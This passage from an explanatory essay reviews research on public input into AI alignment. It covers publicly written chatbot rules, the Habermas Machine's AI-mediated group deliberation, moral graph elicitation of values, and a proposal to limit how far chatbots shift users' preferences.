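A language model then applied the chosen rules to train a chatbot. Huang and colleagues compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own rules, which had about half of their ideas in common with the public's. The chatbot trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Both chatbots also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so any social influence on those ratings remained.

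The experiment shows that members of the public can produce usable rules. It cannot show whether reading other people's statements informed participants or made them conform, because the researchers do not report participants' opinions before and after reading them. A rule may also get high agreement because it is vague. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise the rule "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which people with opposite views could support.

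### Discussion through an AI mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) measured how opinions changed when an AI system, the Habermas Machine, mediated between people in small groups, usually of five. The groups considered questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The experiments had 5,734 participants.

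Each person wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted statements intended to express the group's common ground, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and select the best drafts. Participants ranked those drafts, privately criticised the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A three-to-two split scores 20, and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

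Several findings suggest that this was more than conformity. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change, so learning what the others thought was not enough on its own. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that participants in the mediated groups almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned more about the issue. They also had no direct contact with each other, which reduced the pressure to make a good impression.

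The minority also had some influence. Its opinions came from 29% of group members on average but had a weight of 36% in the revised statements. Even so, the majority side grew more often than the minority side, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

A statement presented as the group's view may create more pressure to conform than five separate opinions do. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how often the statements favoured the majority and how far people moved toward it, but this is weaker evidence than researchers would get by showing everyone the same statement and telling only a random half that it expresses their group's view.

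The best evidence against simple conformity comes from an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After discussion, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Copying the majority would not normally raise support for a minority position, though some of the other 61% may have been neutral rather than opposed. Support for reducing the number of people in prison also rose, from 60% to 75%, but either persuasion or conformity could explain that change.

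The assembly had no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. A change of opinion therefore doesn't show that people became better informed. In the main experiments, the surveys came immediately before and after the discussions, so they cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging people's values leaves out what they can learn from each other. They write that averaging means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". In their alternative, moral graph elicitation, people are asked which of two values is wiser in a particular situation.

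In a trial, GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about real choices they had made and what they had focused on. It then summarised the value behind those choices, and the participant could edit the summary.

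GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. It gives a value more weight when the values it improves on are highly ranked. On the abortion question, this helped "informed autonomy", a value that came from someone with relevant personal experience. It rose to the top as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

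Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. A simple check would be to write each story in both directions and show each version to a random half of participants. If most people accepted both versions, their votes would be better evidence of GPT-4's storytelling than of which value was wiser.

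### Governing how preferences change

Public discussion is meant to improve people's preferences before a model learns from them. Kanwal and Tran also want to govern how the model changes preferences afterwards. Their 2026 proposal, constructive alignment, would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it influences that person.

Under the proposal, a system should avoid creating lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values. The person should endorse the outcome in hindsight, and factual errors that affect their preferences should not grow. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

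A developer could also limit how far preferences move from a baseline, which is an estimate of how they would have developed under some other policy. Suppose that without a new chatbot, 55% of people would prefer longer answers, but among its users the share is 57% after one month, 60% after two and 62% after three. The gaps are 2, 5 and 7 points, which add up to 14. The developer could limit both the gap in any month and the total. To measure the gap, the developer would need a comparison group, such as a panel of people who have had little contact with chatbots.

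Standard RLHF sets no limit on influence, whereas constructive alignment requires the developer to decide openly how much is acceptable. But constructive alignment is only a framework, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits.

Someone also has to choose which changes in preferences are good. A strict limit on such changes could prevent manipulation, but it could also stop a system from helping someone overcome an addiction or a prejudice. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's preferences already reflect such harms. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system.

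Their endorsement test does not avoid the choice, because Bob would pass it after becoming a conspiracy theorist. The rule against increasing factual errors could exclude his conversion, but it does not help when a chatbot teaches people to like longer answers, since that preference need not involve any error.

A representative group with authority over the developer could set the limits. Many members would already use chatbots, which may have affected what changes they consider acceptable. The organisers could ask members to propose limits privately before any discussion, then compare heavy users' proposals with those of people who rarely use chatbots.
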